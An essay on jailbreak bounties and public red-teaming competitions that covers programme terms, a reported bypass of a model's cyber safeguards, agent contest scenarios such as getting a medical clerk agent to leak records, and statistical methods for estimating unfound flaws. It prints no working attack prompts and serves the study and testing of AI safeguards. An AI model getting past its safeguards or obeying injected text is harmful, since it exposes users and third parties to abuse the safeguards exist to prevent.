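# Jailbreak bounties and public red-teaming competitions as searches for what AI models can be made to do

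## What these searches look for, and why finding nothing proves little

A jailbreak bounty is an offer of money for a way around an AI model's safety measures. In a red-teaming competition, many people try to find such ways for prizes. Red teaming, a term from military exercises and computer security, means attacking a system to find its weak points before an enemy does. Both kinds of search have developed since 2022 alongside AI developers' in-house tests, and both use people from outside the company, sometimes vetted specialists and sometimes anyone who signs up.

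These searches often find nothing, and that result is hard to interpret. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 and said that an outside bounty had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing", as quoted by ITPro. A universal jailbreak is, roughly, one method that defeats the safety measures on a whole class of requests. The number of hours alone doesn't show whether Fable 5 had no such weakness, or whether the search was too short or done by the wrong people.

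*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes an "evidential ceiling" that limits how much an empty result can prove. The ceiling is the largest factor by which one result from a feasible test can shift the odds between an elevated risk and an acceptable one. Suppose, for example, that a model which fails once in 10,000 attempts is too risky, and one which fails once in 20,000 is acceptable. A thousand attempts without a failure have a probability of about 90% on the riskier model and 95% on the safer one, so this result shifts the odds towards "acceptable" by a factor of only 1.05. Exactly one failure in the thousand attempts would shift them the other way by a factor of about 1.9.

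Even that is probably generous, because the calculation treats every attempt as a fresh draw. People reuse their own ideas and copy each other's, and a thousand variations on one idea are next to no evidence about the ideas that nobody had. (A skilled tester also learns from each refusal, which works in the other direction, but it is hard to say in advance by how much.)

Experience with other models doesn't favour the optimistic reading either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found some way past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025). Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot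 yet rule out a given harmful capability. None of this shows that Fable 5 had an undiscovered universal jailbreak, which is a much higher bar than some way past the safeguards.

### The vocabulary, on a harmless example

Suppose a school has set up an AI model as a homework helper that should explain mathematics but not give away the answers to a ten-question quiz. Whatever stops it from giving away the answers is a **safeguard**. This could be training that makes the model refuse, or a classifier, which is a smaller AI system that reads the conversation and blocks any reply with an answer in it. In the cases that matter, the safeguard stops the model from giving harmful help, such as help with a weapon.

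A **jailbreak** is an input that gets the model to give help its safeguards should block. A **universal jailbreak** is one way of asking that gets answers to all or nearly all of a set of questions the model should refuse. OpenAI (2025), the developer of ChatGPT, ran a bounty that required one prompt to get answers to ten biological and chemical safety questions, starting from a clean chat.

**Prompt injection** is text that makes an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as a web browser) go against its instructions. The injection is indirect if the agent finds the text in something it reads, such as a web page where a prankster has planted a line that makes the homework helper answer everything in rhyme. It is direct if a pupil types the line in himself.

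**Elicitation** means getting a model to show a behaviour, or reach a level of performance, that it does not show by default. For example, the helper may get a long multiplication wrong when it answers at once but right when a teacher gives it a calculator. The **elicitation gap** is the difference between what a given test got out of a model and what the best available effort could get. If the helper solved 60 of 100 problems in the school's test and solves 80 with a better set-up, the gap is at least 20 problems. It may be larger, because an even better set-up may exist.

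Developers make these distinctions in their payment rules. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026), OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026 pays for planted text that hijacks an agent at least half the time, but leaves jailbreaks to separate private campaigns. OpenAI's example of a jailbreak not worth paying for is one that makes the model use rude language, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*.

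### Blocked abilities and missing ones

People use "elicitation" for two different jobs. One is getting past a refusal, which presupposes that the model has the ability. Fable 5 is an unusually clear case because the same underlying model exists in two configurations. Anthropic's system card describes Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, without the relevant safeguards. The model is already known to be capable of advanced cyber work, so a bounty hunter is trying to get Fable 5 to do what Mythos 5 does on request.

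Raising performance is a different job. A model may refuse nothing, fail at a task, and then succeed once somebody finds a better way to set it up. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual means:

- prompts that encourage the model to break a task down
- tools such as a command line or the internet
- generating many answers and keeping the best
- a scaffold, meaning software around the model that guides it through repeated attempts
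- several copies of the model that criticise each other's work

Better elicitation can improve a model's performance as much as multiplying the computing power spent on training by five to twenty, according to research that AISI cites. Models that fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed with better elicitation, a problem that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, calls the "evals gap," as *Frontier Lag* (2026) recounts. METR (2024), another evaluation group, suggested that testers add a safety margin to their measurements to cover improvements the developer makes before the next round of tests and any that outsiders could make if they stole the model.

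A bounty that ends without a jailbreak provides evidence about the safeguard, but not about what the model could do without it. When a model refuses half the questions in a capability test, the result reflects both the safeguard and the model's capability. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, has a separate stage for bypassing safeguards.

A successful jailbreak may also give the user very little. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government put export controls on it, having learned that Amazon researchers had prompted the model past its safeguards. The model had identified a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then ran weaker models on the same material. Several could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the demonstration. By Anthropic's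 own account, then, the safeguard failed, but the user got nothing that was unavailable elsewhere. Anthropic also says that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and thought them extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic's draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks scores capability gain separately from breadth, ease of use and discoverability. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets the lowest grade, however reliably it works. The draft gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak provides no capability gain today.

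Both jobs have the same limit. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) calls a provider's capability evaluation a lower bound, because it measures only what the provider could bring out with its own prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning budget. Somebody with a better set-up or more computing power can exceed it. A developer can try to imitate the outsiders it worries about, but Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* doubts that any developer can stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community". This is a fair argument for letting some of that community test the model.

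### Who searches, and on what terms

Bounties pay for results. The largest advertised rewards are for universal jailbreaks in biology, and entry to those programmes is restricted. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) and the Bio Bounty Program that OpenAI (2026) announced in July both select participants from applications and require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic also runs a much more open, unpaid channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) present it as an example for the rest.

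| Programme | What counts as a find | Who may enter | Top reward | What finders may publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty | A new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions | Accepted applicants, under NDA | $35,000 | That the programme exists and that they took part; anything else needs Anthropic's consent |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty Program | A universal jailbreak that defeats a fixed biosafety challenge | Accepted applicants, under NDA | $50,000 | Nothing about prompts, outputs or findings |
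| Anthropic, cyber jailbreak channel | A cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 | Anyone, no NDA | None | Their findings, once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic |

Anthropic gives its accepted testers free access to a copy of the live model and its classifiers, so the company can count failed attempts as well as successful ones, but the public cannot. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that developers grade the submissions themselves, using rubrics outsiders cannot see, and have a reason to mark them down because a confirmed universal jailbreak is embarrassing. Both have an interest in the matter (Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself), but the table supports their complaint about secrecy. They also suspect that some capable testers stay away because of the NDAs. If so, a bounty may turn up little partly because those testers did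 not enter.

Competitions are easier to enter than bounties and usually better documented. Gray Swan, an AI security company, relaunched its contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prize money for tactics that jailbreak models from leading developers (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Organisers typically let anyone register, give all entrants the same targets, and log failures as well as successes. Many publish an analysis afterwards, and some release the attempts themselves. With such a log, one can plot a success curve, the running total of finds against attempts, hours or participants. Outsiders can't plot this curve for a bounty that publishes only its winning entries, or only the fact that there were none.

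Anyone who attends an open event can take part. The best-known is the red-teaming exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas in August 2023, where attendees had a short session with models from several developers. People don't attend these events mainly for money. Organisers can keep the conversations and publish a report on them. Each person contributes very little, but organisers hope that a wide mix of people will try things specialists would not think of.

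An in-house team, which here includes testers under contract to the developer, has fewer people than a public programme but far more access. It can test the model with the safeguards off, retrain it, and see which layer of defence stopped an attempt. Outsiders mostly test the finished product, and if they do so outside an official programme they may be breaking the developer's usage policy. AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advise developers to review their safeguards internally and deal with the weaknesses they find before opening a public programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. If a developer follows that advice, outsiders can find only the weaknesses that remain, so a low count of finds doesn't mean that they search badly.

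### From crowdworkers to standing bounties

Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) is an early and unusually full record of a crowd search. The researchers recruited 324 US crowdworkers, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and asked them to talk an AI assistant into saying harmful or offensive things. The Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Each conversation counted as one attack and usually lasted one to four turns. At every turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful, which gave them two chances to get a harmful reply. Afterwards they rated their own success from 0 to 4. The workers did not know which model they were talking to. The models came in three sizes and four types, from a plain language model to one trained on human feedback to be helpful and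 harmless.

They made 38,961 attacks and rated about 35% of them successful. That percentage is uncertain because reviewers who rated a sample of 1,000 transcripts showed only poor to fair agreement with each other and with the original attacker (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement, rising to 0.49 on a plain yes or no). The number of attacks also overstates how widely the crowd searched. About 50 workers produced about 80% of the attacks, and some of them kept reusing one template with the words changed, as one might expect when workers are paid by the set.

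The crowd's nearly 39,000 attempts also missed whole types of attack. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks on the models' ability to write code, although the training data included Python. In their own informal testing, they found successful types of attack that were absent from the data they released. This doesn't show that insiders search better per hour, because informal testing gives no rate to compare with the crowd's.

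Public contests followed in 2023, among them HackAPrompt, an online competition in which entrants tried to make models override their instructions. Anthropic announced a bounty for universal jailbreaks in the summer of 2024, and later ran a second with HackerOne, a bug-bounty platform, to test classifiers it had not yet deployed. In July 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get its ten questions answered, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. A year later, OpenAI made its biology bounty permanent and set the reward for a universal jailbreak at $50,000.

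In 2022 a developer's own staff found what 324 outsiders had missed, and in 2026 outsiders reported a bypass within days of a release that had its developer's strongest safeguards yet. These two cases point in opposite directions and don't settle much. To judge a search that found nothing, one needs to know how much outsiders find that insiders missed, and how quickly new finds become rarer as the search goes on.

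## How finds should grow as a search grows

Take a model with a single flaw, which every attempt has the same chance p of hitting. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one attempt in 1,000 triggers a flaw, a hundred attempts have about a 10% chance of finding it, a thousand have a 63% chance, and three thousand have a 95% chance.

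The same formula limits what p can be after a search that found nothing. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would have made such a run of failures less than 5% likely. (1 − p)ⁿ falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so this is the 95% upper bound on p after n failures, a shortcut called the "rule of three". A thousand failures give a bound of 0.3%, and a tester needs 300,000 failures in a row to lower it to 1 in 100,000.

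A thousand attempts without a success can't rule out a flaw that an attacker would very likely find in another thousand. If p were 0.3%, the upper bound, a second search of that length would have a 95% chance of succeeding.

The calculation also depends on the number of attempts. The thousand hours of bounty testing on Fable 5 would be 10,000 attempts at six minutes each, which would give a bound of 0.03%, or 100 attempts at ten hours each, which would give a bound of 3%.

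### Many flaws, some much rarer than others

A real model probably has many flaws, and some are far easier to hit than others. If flaw i has the chance pᵢ per attempt, the expected number of distinct flaws found after n attempts is the sum of their separate chances:

Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

where Σ means adding up over all the flaws. Imagine a model with forty flaws, ten at each of four levels of rarity. The columns of the table show how many of each ten a search finds on average.

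| Attempts | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | All forty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 6.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 7.4 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 17.4 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 1.0 | 27.3 |
| 100,000 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 36.3 |

Each tenfold increase in effort adds about ten finds, and the rarest come last. On a linear scale, the success curve rises steeply and then looks flat. After 10,000 attempts, another thousand add less than half a find on average, although about 13 flaws remain. A million attempts find all forty, and growth ends there only because the example contains no flaw rarer than 1 in 100,000. In a real search, nobody knows how many attempts it would take to reach that point.

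The attack success rate reflects almost none of this. If each attempt can hit at most one flaw, about 11% of attempts succeed at every stage of the search, and nearly all of those successes come from the ten most common flaws. Fixing those ten cuts the rate to 1.1%, which looks like a tenfold improvement, but thirty flaws remain.

Software testers have measured curves of this kind using fuzzing, in which one program (the fuzzer) feeds another program random inputs and checks for crashes. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total. They estimated what more machines would find by rescaling the time, so that a bug found eight hours into a run counted as a bug found after one hour on eight machines.

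Within a fixed time, each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of new bugs, so finding linearly more bugs takes exponentially more machines. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly and without overhead. Of six programs that Böhme and Falk fuzzed for four days or more, three showed even slower growth in the number of inputs that triggered new behaviour.

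Finding the same bugs again takes less computing than finding new ones. A single machine took almost six hours to crash 166 of the runs, and 512 machines would have needed less than a minute, a figure that comes from dividing the time by the number of machines. For a developer, this is the difference between checking that a known jailbreak no longer works and looking for one that nobody has reported.

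The exponential rise in attempts needed to find more flaws depends on how the chances of finding each flaw are spread. Böhme and Falk reproduced it in simulations with a power law, meaning a few very common flaws and a great many very rare ones, and the forty-flaw example has a similar spread. This pattern doesn't hold if all flaws are equally likely to be found. Forty flaws that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being found per attempt give about 4 finds after 100 attempts, 25 after 1,000 and all 40 after 10,000.

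It also fails if there is only one flaw, because doubling a short search then nearly doubles the chance of finding it. This may better describe a bounty on a universal jailbreak, since a model might have one, a few or none. We can only tell from competition records which pattern fits a competition with many targets.

### Estimating what nobody has found

Nobody knows the chances pᵢ in a real search, but the record of finds contains some information about the flaws testers haven't found. Nearly all of that information is in the rarest finds. Few kinds of flaw are likely to be missing if testers have hit every kind they know of dozens of times, but there are probably many more if most kinds turned up only once.

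Alan Turing made this idea precise while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and I. J. Good later published it. Let f₁ be the number of kinds that the search has hit exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the discovery probability, the chance that the next attempt finds a kind not seen before, is

f₁ / n

To see why, we can remove one attempt at random from the record. The probability that it was the only one of its kind is f₁/n, and if it was, it would have been new to someone who had seen all the others.

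Ecologists, who want to know how many species they have missed, use an estimator called Chao1. It also needs f₂, the number of kinds hit exactly twice, and puts the number of unseen kinds at no fewer than about

f₁² / (2f₂)

Chao1 gives a lower bound. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies it to lost music, describes the result as the minimum expected number of unseen species. We can test both estimators on the forty-flaw model, where we know the right answer. The figures are averages over many imagined searches.

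| Attempts | Kinds found | Seen once (f₁) | Seen twice (f₂) | Good–Turing: chance that the next attempt finds a new kind | Chao1: unseen kinds, at least | Unseen kinds in fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 7.4 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 4.7% | 6 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 17.4 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 0.47% | 6 | 23 |
| 10,000 | 27.3 | 4.6 | 1.9 | 0.046% | 6 | 13 |
| 100,000 | 36.3 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 0.0037% | 4 | 4 |

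Good–Turing matches the true chance in every row. Chao1 is far too low until the last row, where nearly all the remaining flaws are equally rare. Only under that condition is Chao1 a fair estimate of the total rather than just a minimum.

Many people would misread the third row. After 10,000 attempts, a third of the flaws are still there, even though the next attempt has only about a 1 in 2,200 chance of finding a new one. A small team would reasonably think it had finished, but the users of a popular model could make another 2,200 attempts in a morning.

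Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought these estimators from ecology into software testing. His main example is a week-long run of the fuzzer AFL on a library that reads image files. The "species" are paths, the routes an input can take through the program's code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found 4,944 paths, of which it had seen 447 once and 70 twice. Good–Turing therefore gives a chance of 7 in a million that the next input takes a new path, and Chao1 gives about 1,430 unseen paths. By 24 hours, 95 paths had been seen once and 42 twice. The estimated chance of a new path had fallen to 0.8 in a million, and the estimated number of unseen paths had fallen to about 107.

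By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, about 450 more than at 12 hours and about 300 more than at 24 hours. So the first Chao1 figure, supposedly a minimum, was about three times too high, and the second was about three times too low. Böhme also ran ten 100-hour campaigns on each of six programs, and reports that the estimates became less biased and more precise as the number of inputs grew. The estimates seem good enough to tell a search that is nearly done from one that isn't, but a single estimate from the middle of a run is not very reliable.

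The week-long run found no crashes, so if one counts only crashes, f₁ is zero and Good–Turing gives a zero chance of finding one next, which is absurd. Böhme counts paths instead. An input that causes the first crash must do something that no earlier input did, so the chance of a first crash can't be higher than the chance of a new path. Lee and Böhme, in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, define the residual risk as the probability that the next test finds a new bug, and the discovery probability as the probability that it finds anything new.

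A jailbreak bounty that has had no successful attempts could in principle use the same method. Organisers would sort all the failed attempts in their log by what the model did, count the kinds of behaviour that occurred exactly once, and use that count to calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next attempt succeeds.

Organisers would also have to decide what counts as one kind of jailbreak. A fuzzer can identify a path automatically, but there is no agreed list of kinds of jailbreak. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) shows how much depends on this choice, using units of text from language-model benchmarks. When two units had to share at least half of their combined vocabulary to count as one kind, nearly every unit was its own kind, and the estimated chance of finding a new kind stayed near 100%. When a quarter was enough, the same data gave limited totals of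 about 191 kinds for one benchmark and 550 for another. An organiser could therefore make a search look nearly complete or hardly begun by changing the sorting rule. Biologists have this trouble too. Böhme cites a study in which bumblebee experts were right only 60% of the time about whether two pictures showed the same species.

No estimator can account for what lies outside the area searched. Böhme compares this to a world survey of rain forests that leaves out Madagascar, where many species live nowhere else. The survey would miss all of those species, and the counts from other forests would not reveal the gap. Similarly, if everyone in a crowd writes in English, their results provide no information about flaws that appear only in another language.

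### People who think alike

So far every attempt has been independent of the others. People in the same competition share ideas, so one person's failure makes the next person's failure more likely. A standard formula from survey statistics puts a size on the loss. If every two of n searchers have results with correlation ρ (0 for unrelated results, 1 for identical ones), together they are worth about

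n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent searchers. With ρ at 0.1, a hundred people count for about nine and a thousand for about ten. However large the crowd grows, it never counts for more than 1/ρ.

The formula is exact only for estimating an average, such as the mean attack success rate, when every searcher's result has the same variance and every pair of results has the same correlation. It then gives the number of independent searchers whose average would be equally precise. If the correlation is negative, as can happen when people deliberately divide up the search, this number is larger than the actual number of searchers.

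ρ alone doesn't determine the chance that at least one person succeeds. Suppose a hundred searchers each have a 10% chance of breaking a randomly chosen model, with a correlation of 0.1 between any two. By the formula, they are equivalent to nine independent people, who would break the model about 62% of the time. But the correlation could arise because nobody in the crowd has the right idea for 47% of models, while each person has a 19% chance of breaking any of the others. The hundred would then succeed on 53% of models, and recruiting more people like them wouldn't help. If the chances instead varied smoothly from model to model, following a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1), the hundred would succeed on about 90% of models with the same correlation.

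So for bounties, the formula is at best a reason not to judge a search by its number of participants. One person from a different background might contribute more than the next hundred participants. It takes data to determine how many more finds extra participants bring.

### Forecasts from near misses

The estimators above treat an attempt as a hit or a miss. Language models allow a finer measure, because the same prompt may get a refusal on most tries and a harmful answer occasionally. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability that a given prompt produces a given behaviour, which it calls the prompt's elicitation probability. A prompt that works once in 500 tries will usually look like a failure in an ordinary test, but by this measure it counts as a near miss.

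They wanted to use a test of 900 prompts to predict how effective the best prompt among, say, 90,000 would be. They took the ten prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities p and converted each p to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fitted that line and extended it to 90,000 prompts.

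To illustrate the straight line with invented figures, suppose the best of 100 prompts works once in 10,000 tries (10⁻⁴) and the best of 1,000 works once in 100 (10⁻²). If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in prompts, the best of 10,000 will work one time in ten and the best of 100,000 about one time in three. A tester who stopped at 1,000 prompts would have seen almost only refusals.

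Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested this on Claude models with requests for instructions on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another Claude model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the success probability of the best prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been much larger. In absolute terms the errors were below 0.02, since the probabilities were mostly tiny. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, against 72% for a simpler method that fitted one bell curve to all the scores. This is an advantage because underestimates can lead developers to think a model is safer than it is.

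Most of these experiments measured the chance that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation but is much narrower than the chance of any useful answer. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. They report that in 75% of cases the forecasts correctly predicted when the best prompt would work more than half the time.

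An attacker who has no good prompt can still succeed by trying many bad ones. The chance that at least one of a set of different prompts works is 1 minus the product of their separate chances of failure. If an attacker tries 100,000 prompts once each, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of working, the chance of at least one success is 63%. Jones and colleagues found this pattern in their data, with a high total risk in cases where no single prompt was reliable.

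They also used the forecasts to choose between two automated attackers, a cheap model that writes weaker prompts and a more expensive one that writes better prompts. The forecasts identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the attacker that won more often. When the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. In one case the cheap model was the better choice because it could send ten times as many prompts, even though the expensive model's prompts were better and its results improved faster as the number of prompts grew. Anyone choosing between a few experts and a large crowd faces much the same calculation.

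Ecologists' rule of thumb, which Böhme repeats, is to extrapolate to no more than twice the sample size, but Jones and colleagues forecast up to several hundred times beyond theirs. They went further partly because they measured probabilities instead of hits and misses, and partly because they assumed the line would stay straight.

Related work repeatedly tries each harmful request on a fixed list. Hughes and colleagues found in 2024 that the share of requests that get through follows a power law in the number of attempts. That share is coverage, the proportion of targets that somebody has broken at least once. Jones and colleagues name this finding as the closest precedent for their own scaling result.

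*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) derives the shape of such curves from differences between prompts. If the model stays safe on a prompt with probability P, it stays safe through k attempts with probability Pᵏ, and the share of prompts still unbroken is the average of Pᵏ over all prompts. If one prompt works 10% of the time and another works 0.1% of the time, the attack success rate is about 5%, the same as for two prompts that each work 5% of the time. After a hundred attempts at each prompt, however, expected coverage is 55% for the unequal pair and 99% for the equal pair. The unbroken share eventually shrinks exponentially if every prompt has at least some minimum chance of working, but much more slowly, as a power of k, if the chances run smoothly down to zero.

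*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses the results of a few attempts to predict coverage after many, by fitting a beta distribution to the success chances of the different requests. One of the distribution's two parameters, α, determines how fast the share of unbroken requests falls as attempts increase. If α is one half, making a hundred times as many attempts cuts that share by about a factor of ten. The method has the same weakness as in the forty-flaw example, because a small test gives little information about the requests that almost never work, and those requests determine coverage after many attempts.

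*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes the model to make its rare failures easier to forecast, rather than changing the estimator. It tests this in a harmless game where prompts are meant to extract a secret password.

### When searchers learn and targets change

All these calculations assume that the target stays the same, that attempts are similar enough to count as draws from one pool, and that searchers don't change their methods as they go. None of these assumptions holds well in bounties and competitions. If a developer patches the model halfway through, a new search begins, and the earlier counts describe only the unpatched model. An "attempt" may be one message or a conversation that took a week. Searchers also change their methods as they learn, and their ability to learn is the main reason to hire people.

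After a thousand failures, the rule of three puts an upper bound of 0.3% on the average chance of success per attempt, but if attackers learn, their latest attempts may be far better than the average. Suppose the first 999 attempts had no chance of working and the last, by somebody who had understood the safeguard, had a 90% chance. All thousand would still fail 10% of the time, which is too often for the usual 5% standard to rule out. Another attempt like the last would have a 90% chance of working, far above the 0.3% bound.

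The growth formula fails more visibly, because it assumes that the chances pᵢ stay fixed. AFL keeps any input that reaches new code and builds further inputs from it, so each discovery makes nearby ones easier to find. In Böhme's week-long run, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 just before six hours, but then it surged and ended above 5,000. Ten minutes into the same run, the extrapolated share of the program's statements that AFL would have executed by minute 15 was 71.7%, but the actual share was 83.3%.

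This is a problem for stopping rules. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, by Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, discusses ending a run when discoveries fall below a set rate, such as ten new branches of code in 15 minutes. That kind of rule might well have ended Böhme's run during the false plateau. Likewise, a competition that yields little for a week could still produce a burst of finds after one good idea.

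Good–Turing and Chao1 estimates depend on how often people repeat a find, which in a crowd depends on social norms and payouts. Suppose a thousand attempts have hit five kinds of flaw once each and two kinds twice each. The Good–Turing estimate is a 0.5% chance that the next attempt finds a new kind, and the Chao1 estimate is about six unseen kinds. If other entrants then copy three of the single finds and use each several times, only two kinds will have been seen once. The estimates fall to 0.2% and one unseen kind, although nobody has looked anywhere new.

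A rule that pays only for new finds has the opposite effect. If a bounty discards duplicates, its list may contain twenty kinds that each appear once. When nothing appears twice, Chao1 uses a special formula, f₁(f₁ − 1)/2, which gives 190 unseen kinds here. That number results from the payment rule. Böhme says his framework does not apply to testing tools that try to take a new path with every input, and a crowd that avoids all known methods is rather like such a tool.

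In 2018 Böhme was not very worried about adaptive search, because he expected a fuzzer like AFL to run out of discoveries to build on and so, in the long run, to behave like one that doesn't learn. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) focused on adaptive bias, which arises because the probability of discovering a specific error rises over time, and introduced two new classes of estimators to deal with it. According to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), that work showed that existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk. The problem is still open. According to *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026), adaptive bias prevents accurate estimates of how much of a program a modern fuzzer can reach. There is even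 less reason to expect the bias to fade with human searchers, who can return from a break with a new approach.

The correlation between searchers also changes during a contest. People may start with different ideas and converge once a leaderboard or a chat channel shows what works, so ρ measured in the first week is weak evidence of its value in the last.

In forecasting from near misses, Jones and colleagues assume that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, and they say they did not study adaptive attackers. Extending the line from 1,000 prompts to 100,000 therefore predicts what the same prompt writer would achieve with more tries, but not what would happen if somebody read the refusals and wrote a different sort of prompt.

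One partial remedy is to test an estimator where the answer is known. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes running estimators on artificial programs where researchers know exactly how much a fuzzer can reach, and changing the unit of sampling to see whether the estimate changes. Competition organisers could plant known weaknesses in a practice model and count how many the crowd finds. They could also compute the same estimate per message, per conversation and per participant. Planted weaknesses may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so an accurate estimate on the practice model would be only weak evidence that the estimator works on the real one. But if the crowd missed half of the planted weaknesses and Chao1 estimated only two unseen kinds, organisers would have good reason not to trust its estimate for the real model.

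## Success curves from prompt-hacking and agent competitions

Competition records can help test these formulas against real attempts, but the early public contests are hard to use for this. In HackAPrompt (2023), entrants worked through increasingly difficult levels, trying to make a model produce a set phrase. In Tensor Trust (2023), an online game, players wrote defences for their own accounts and tried to break into others'. In a 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on machine-learning security, teams gave a model a secret to keep and then tried to extract each other's secrets. An "attempt" meant something different in each contest, and in the last two the players wrote the defences, so the targets varied as much as the attacks.

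Microsoft's LLMail-Inject was one of the four official competitions at the next SaTML conference. According to MSRC's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025), it ran from December 2024 to February 2025, and entrants developed indirect prompt injections against specific defences. The organisers' dataset paper, *LLMail-Inject* (2025), explains that they held the competition because researchers had proposed many defences but done little systematic testing against attackers who adapt.

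### The 2025 agent contest

Gray Swan has published detailed counts for two contests that targeted AI agents. The earlier contest ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on the company's online platform, the Arena. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) analysed it in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*.

Each of the 44 scenarios gave an agent a job, simulated tools and a set of rules. In one, entrants had to get a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records to reveal another patient's records. In another, they had to get a pharmaceutical sales agent to sell at least 1,250 vials of insulin at ten times the legal price. The agents ran on 22 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers, including some that were not yet public. In some scenarios entrants talked to the agent directly, and in others they planted text in something it would read.

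Gray Swan hid the models' names and released the scenarios in four weekly waves. Automated judges made the first decision on each submission, and entrants could appeal to human experts at AISI. The $171,800 prize pool rewarded the number of successes, speed, and being the first to break a given model in a given scenario.

Almost 2,000 people took part. They made about 1.8 million attempts, over 62,000 of which succeeded, and they broke every model in every scenario. Gray Swan (2025) published the counts for each model. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning (1,613 of 110,089 attempts, or 1.47%) and most often against Llama 3.3 70B (4,951 of 76,228, or 6.49%).

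The 22 models and 44 scenarios made 968 model-scenario pairs, so at most 968 of the 62,137 successes, or 1.6%, were the first for their pair. In the rest, someone had already got the same model to do the same thing, though perhaps in a different way.

The leaderboard seems to have hit a ceiling for the same reason. Gray Swan ranked entrants by "unique breaks", with speed as the tie-breaker, and the top five all finished on exactly 924. Since 924 is 21 times 44, these five had probably broken every pair that counted, so further successes could not raise their scores. It is unclear why 21 models counted and not 22, but two of them joined late.

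### Why one contest has two success rates

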